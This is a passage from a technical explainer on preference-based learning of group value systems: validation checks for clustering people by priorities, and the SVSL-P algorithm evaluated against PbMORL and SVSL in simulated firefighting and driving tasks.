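The simulated answers have to be as inconsistent as real ones. If the fitted model gives a probability of 0.95 to choices that people make only 80% of the time, the simulated people will be too consistent. The chance gain will then be too small, and the groups found in the real data will look more convincing than they are. Researchers can check this by taking all the pairs with a predicted probability near 0.8 and counting how often people chose the option predicted to be more likely.

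Passing this test shows that people differ, but not that they form groups. To check for groups, researchers can run a second simulation in which each person's weights come from a smooth distribution, such as one fitted with a mixed logit model. If splitting the simulated society into groups improves the fit as much as it did for the real one, the groups are best treated as a summary of continuous variation. If the improvement is clearly larger for the real society, that is evidence against only the simulated distribution, since another smooth distribution might match the data.

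A third simulation can include groups with the sizes and weights the study found. If the program fails to recover these groups, the study had too little data to support its conclusion.

**Agreement between seeds** tests whether the search is stable. A seed is the number that determines a program's random starting point. In the Swiss study, group sizes varied fairly little across ten seeds, with standard deviations of 13, 14 and 2 people, but groups of similar size can contain different people. A better measure is the share of pairs of people for which two runs agree on whether the two belong together. With groups as unequal as the Swiss ones, random assignments would agree on about 50% of pairs. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, giving 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings.

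If agreement between runs is low, individual memberships are too unreliable to interpret. High agreement is weaker evidence, because every run uses the same data and may fit the same accidental patterns. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting each person's answers in half and assigning people to groups separately from each half. With two equal groups, the halves would agree for about 89% of people if each half misplaced 6%, and for about 50% if people answered at random.

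**Information criteria** such as BIC penalise the parameters that another group adds, which are two free weights and a group share when there are three values. With 388 people, adding a group improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 9, or about 12 if the sample size is taken as the 3,492 choices. BIC is quick to calculate, but the likelihood must use the probability of each person's answers averaged over all the groups. Using only the best-fitting group for each person would count lucky matches as real fit. BIC is also less reliable when a neural network learns a new grounding for each number of groups, because the number of parameters is then a poor guide to the model's flexibility. In a continuous population, the number of groups with the best BIC tends to grow with the sample, so it is not an estimate of how many groups exist.

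**Traits not used in fitting**, such as trip purpose or income, can show that the groups reflect more than random variation in the answers. To test a link between a trait and the groups, researchers can shuffle the trait among people many times and count how often the shuffled data show a link at least as strong. They should name the traits in advance, since on average one in twenty unrelated traits will pass a 5% test by chance. A link can also appear without separate groups, because business travellers could be more common at the hurried end of a continuous range. The lack of a link is only weak evidence against the groups, since people with the same income and education can have very different priorities.

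The questions can also create a link. If business travellers mostly compared long trips and shoppers mostly compared short ones, the program might separate them by the trips they saw, even if both groups would make the same choices when shown the same pairs. Giving everyone a few of the same pairs would reveal this and let researchers compare people's answers directly.

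## Learning group value systems for decisions made in sequence

The Swiss travellers chose between complete options, but a firefighter or a driver makes many small decisions, each of which changes what is possible next. In their 2026 paper, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the method to such cases. The program has to learn both how each group ranks courses of action and how to act on each group's behalf.

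### Whole courses of action as entities

The standard model for decisions in sequence is the **Markov decision process**. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for what happens next, which depends only on the current state and action. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Following one produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions from start to finish. Each entity is a whole trajectory, as in the earlier simulations of individual firefighters and drivers.

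Every action earns one reward for each value, and these numbers together form a **reward vector**. A trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of its rewards for that value:

$$A_v(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t R_v(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 if later steps count as much as earlier ones. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. A group's value system is again a weighted sum of the discounted totals for each value. Adding up rewards over steps suits fuel use better than keeping promises, which fits the formula only if the state records the promises.

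The firefighting simulation has five actions and 400 states, which combine the fire's intensity, the number of people inside, the equipment, the firefighter's knowledge of the situation and the firefighter's health. The table gives the total rewards for five courses of action that start with a small fire, one person inside, equipment that is not ready and a firefighter who knows little about the situation. The last two columns give the totals for firefighters who weight professionalism at 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest of the weight on proximity.

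| Course | Actions | Professionalism | Proximity | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Suppress aggressively, evacuate | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Equip | Prepare equipment, suppress aggressively, evacuate | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Study | Update knowledge, prepare equipment, suppress aggressively, evacuate | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.86 | 2.24 |
| Contain | Update knowledge, prepare equipment, contain the fire, evacuate | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.64 | 2.16 |
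| Improvise | Contain the fire, evacuate | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.56 |

Equip beats Improvise on both values, so nobody who cares about them has a reason to improvise. The four courses other than Improvise make up the **Pareto front**, the set of options that no alternative beats on one value without losing on another. A firefighter's weights determine which of the four is best. Rush is best when the weight on professionalism is below 0.11, Equip between 0.11 and 0.36, Study between 0.36 and 0.71, and Contain above 0.71.

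### Correct rankings and bad behaviour

A program could learn rewards from recorded rescues and then search for the policy that earns the most reward. That policy can produce terrible behaviour even when the rewards rank every recorded rescue correctly.

Suppose nobody in the recordings ever updates their knowledge twice. The true reward for professionalism is 1 for the first update and −1 for every further one, since the firefighter has nothing left to learn. A program trained only on first updates may give every update a reward of 1 and still rank the recorded rescues perfectly. But a rescue in the simulation can last 50 steps, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward for professionalism will make the firefighter update their knowledge 50 times, for a learned total of 50 and a true total of −48.

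Such errors are likely because the search for a better policy favours actions that the rewards overestimate, including ones nobody took in the recordings. A person asked to compare the 50 updates with an ordinary rescue would notice the problem immediately, though testing the rewards on more recordings of the same kind would not reveal it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore collect new comparisons during training, using trajectories from the current policies.

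### The questions PbMORL asks

Their algorithm, SVSL-P, builds on PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) designed in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to replace hand-written rewards with comparisons. PbMORL learns a reward vector and a single policy that takes a set of weights as an input. If the user's priorities change, the policy can act on the new weights without retraining.

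In PbMORL, a single teacher compares pairs of behaviors under given weights. In a driving task, the teacher might have to say which of two drives is better if safety counts for 0.7 and speed for 0.3. The teacher judges 300 pairs in each round, under ten random sets of weights. Mu and colleagues' teacher was a script with access to the true rewards, and in most tests the resulting policies were about as good as ones trained directly on those rewards. A person would find the questions much harder, because they would have to set aside their own priorities and apply numerical weights without knowing the scale that gives those weights a meaning.

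People can answer SVSL-P's questions from their own point of view, saying which drive they prefer and which is better for safety, comfort and so on. The method therefore needs answers from many people, whereas PbMORL can learn from one teacher because the weights in its questions cover the different priorities.

Neither method lets people say that they cannot compare two courses. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that this answer is informative because it shows where values conflict. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the difference between the two courses varies more from one value to another. People would be more likely to give that answer when comparing Rush with Contain than when comparing Equip with Improvise, where one course is better on both values.

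If people may answer that two options are incomparable, training can stop short of the best solution, as expectation-maximization can. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model that treats incomparability in the way they require makes the fitting problem convex. Allowing the answer would also change the definition of a value system, which requires a complete ordering, because somebody who refuses to trade lives against procedure does not have one.

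### SVSL-P step by step

The algorithm first runs SVSL, the 2025 method for one-off choices, on recorded comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85. This gives it a rough grounding and a first set of groups. It then repeats four steps, with the settings below taken from the firefighting experiment:

1. **Act.** Pick one group's weights at random and take an action with the current policy for those weights. Some actions are random, half of them at first and 5% by the end, so that the program also tries things the policy would not choose.
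2. **Ask.** After every 500 actions, choose 11 of the 15 people and 300 pairs of trajectories, mostly close to what the current policies do. Each person compares every pair overall and on each value.
3. **Refit.** Reassign people to the groups that best fit their answers, then adjust the rewards and weights. Merge groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, and recalculate the rewards for the stored experience.
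4. **Improve the policy.** Train the single weight-conditioned policy on that experience, using the new rewards.

The last step happens after every action, while asking and refitting happen only once per round. Policy training uses Envelope Q-learning (EQL), an existing algorithm that estimates the future reward on each value for every action and set of weights. After 200,000 actions, the program has a shared reward vector, a set of groups with their weights, and a policy. To act for a group, it gives the policy that group's weights. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains one way of behaving for all groups.

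Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe this feedback as less intensive than PbMORL's. That is fair for the difficulty of each question, but the settings imply a very large number of questions. In the firefighting task, 400 rounds with 11 people and 300 pairs per person make 1.32 million comparisons. Each comparison has three answers, so SVSL-P uses roughly 4 million answers, while PbMORL used about 1.5 million in the same task. The average person would judge 88,000 pairs, which would take about 240 hours at ten seconds a pair. The researchers acknowledge that real applications will require fewer queries.

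### Two simulated societies

Both experiments used simulated people. To build them, the researchers first trained EQL on the true rewards and ran the resulting policy with 50 evenly spaced sets of weights. They then kept one set of weights for each point on the Pareto front that EQL had found, and created several agents with those weights.

The firefighting society has 15 agents, three for each of five value systems. The other society has 28 agents, two for each of 14 value systems. Its agents judge how a car drives through a grid of roads, based on the values of achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy areas).

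Each agent's recorded data came from 200 trajectories. About 80% followed the agent's own best policy with occasional random actions, and the rest were entirely random. The researchers drew 200 pairs for the overall preference and 200 for each value, and kept half for testing. They ran every method ten times with different random seeds.

The experiments compared SVSL-P with SVSL and PbMORL. SVSL learns no policies, so EQL was trained on SVSL's final rewards. PbMORL finds no groups, so it was given as many evenly spaced sets of weights as there were agents. Each agent was then assigned to the set that fit it best, and the unused sets were dropped.

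The table gives averages of two measures, both calculated for the groups' policies only. **Hypervolume** is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. It is 4.60 for the four undominated rescues in the earlier example, with the reference point at zero on both values. **Maximum utility loss** is the largest amount, over all possible weights, by which the best learned policy falls short of the best policy on the reference front. Higher hypervolume and lower loss are better. The car's hypervolume is in units of 100,000.

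| Task and method | Groups found | Representativeness | Coherence for each value | Hypervolume | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, SVSL | 2 | 0.915 | 0.860, 0.858 | 0.0 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 2 to 4 | 0.922 | 0.863, 0.920 | 31.39 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 4 or 5 | 0.968 | 0.967, 0.951 | 38.83 | 0.17 |
| Car, SVSL | 1 to 5 | 0.771 | 0.775, 0.682, 0.628 | 0.475 | 18.56 |
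| Car, PbMORL | 5 to 9 | 0.890 | 0.884, 0.750, 0.649 | 1.191 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 4 to 6 | 0.908 | 0.886, 0.883, 0.748 | 1.175 | 1.52 |

The coherence figures cover professionalism and proximity in the firefighting task, and achievement, safety and comfort in the car task. EQL with the true rewards reached a hypervolume of 40.52 in the firefighting task and 1.233 in the car task.

### What the new questions added

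The value systems learned for the SVSL firefighters predicted choices well but led to poor behaviour, which a study reporting only representativeness would have missed. The value systems matched 91.5% of the held-out choices, but the policies had a hypervolume of 0, so none of them scored above zero on both values. Pointless actions lose a firefighter one point per step on each value, as does becoming incapacitated. A loss of about 47 therefore suggests that these firefighters wasted most of their 50 steps.

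SVSL-P avoided the failure, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the choice of trajectories. SVSL had 100 training pairs per agent for each kind of question, or 1,500 pairs for the whole firefighting society. SVSL-P added nearly 900 times as many. A fairer test would give SVSL the same number of extra comparisons from ordinary recordings. If its policies still failed, the choice of trajectories would likely explain SVSL-P's improvement.

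SVSL-P is more directly comparable with PbMORL, because both methods collected new answers during training. Among the firefighters, SVSL-P was clearly better on every measure in the table, and its advantage in utility loss was about five times the standard error of the difference. In the car task, SVSL-P represented the agents' choices and the meaning of safety better, but this did not clearly lead to better driving. Its advantage in utility loss, 0.26, was smaller than its standard error of about 0.29, and PbMORL had a slightly higher hypervolume.

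Some of SVSL-P's lead may come from how the researchers adapted PbMORL. SVSL-P could adjust its weights to fit the agents, whereas PbMORL had to use the fixed, evenly spaced sets of weights. PbMORL also received no initial set of recorded comparisons and no separate questions about each value. The researchers partly compensated by training it for 250,000 steps instead of 200,000. Letting PbMORL adjust its weights after training would show how much of the gap the fixed sets caused.

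The car's hypervolume also makes the methods look more alike than they may be, because the reference point is far away, at −40 for achievement and −50 for safety and comfort. A policy scoring 0 on all three values would already have a hypervolume of 1.0. Most of the 1.175 and 1.191 therefore comes from avoiding very bad results, and is a weak measure of how well the policies cover the agents' different priorities.

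### Missing groups and shared policies

Merging the car task's 14 true value systems into four to six groups may be partly harmless. The training relies on differences in people's answers, so it has little basis for separating two sets of weights that rank nearly all drives alike. Even some of the groups it kept apart were very similar, with conciseness averaging only 0.044.

Still, the groups' value systems predicted about 9% of the held-out choices incorrectly, and the utility loss does not show which agents were worse off. It is calculated as if each set of weights gets the best of the learned policies, but an agent gets its own group's policy, so the loss for an agent in the wrong group could be larger. Comparing each agent's total under its group's policy with the best total it could have had would measure this loss directly, and is easy to do in a simulation.

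Different groups sometimes received the same policy. In the earlier example, the firefighters with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on professionalism both choose Study, but the one at 0.4 ranks Equip second, while the one at 0.6 ranks Contain second. They disagree on two of the ten possible pairs, so it makes sense for a program that learns from comparisons to put them in separate groups.

Whether to merge the groups depends on what the study is for. A fire service that wants instructions for this situation needs only one policy for both groups. The groups should stay separate if the aim is to describe the staff's priorities, or to learn a policy that also has to work in other situations. For example, the two firefighters might want different things if the equipment needed for Study were missing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm should combine such groups.

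Many policies also fell slightly short of the best available. In the firefighting task, 47.1% of the SVSL-P groups' policies lay on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The policies that missed the front were usually close to it, since the maximum utility loss averaged 0.17 and the best totals were roughly between 5 and 7. They may have missed the front because the program trains its policy on weights from across the whole range, including many that no group holds. The researchers suggest concentrating the training on the groups' own weights.

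Nobody knows the true front for the car, so the researchers used the one EQL found. If EQL missed a better way of driving, the loss figures would not reflect it.

### Assumptions built into the simulations

Every simulated agent used the same true rewards, so all of them agreed exactly on what each value means. The experiments therefore cannot show how SVSL-P performs when people understand a value such as comfort differently. Even with perfect agreement, a value's meaning can be hard to learn. SVSL-P reached a coherence of only 0.748 for comfort in the car task, although 1 was possible for every value. In a study of real people, researchers could easily mistake a figure like that for disagreement about what comfort means.

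The agents were also bound to suit the weighted sum, because each one's priorities came from a set of weights. Some Pareto fronts have points that no weights can select. Suppose the firefighter had another option, Compromise, which scored 2.5 for professionalism and 1.3 for proximity. No other option beats it on both values. But Equip has a higher total when the weight on professionalism is below about 0.36, and Study has a higher total when the weight is above that. Compromise never has the highest total, so no group's policy would choose it.

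Tossing a coin to choose between Equip and Study would average 2.55 and 1.35, which is better than Compromise on both values. That may be good enough over many fires, but in any single fire the firefighter would still follow one of the two more extreme courses, and someone who wants a balanced rescue every time would have reason to object.

The answers that SVSL-P already collects could help here. Mu and colleagues prove that comparisons on one value at a time are enough to identify every point on a Pareto front, including those that no set of weights can select. The proof assumes that a perfect teacher compares every pair of policies, which is impractical for a large task. With a short list of candidate courses, however, a program could use people's answers about professionalism and proximity to remove the dominated ones, then let people choose from the rest, including Compromise.
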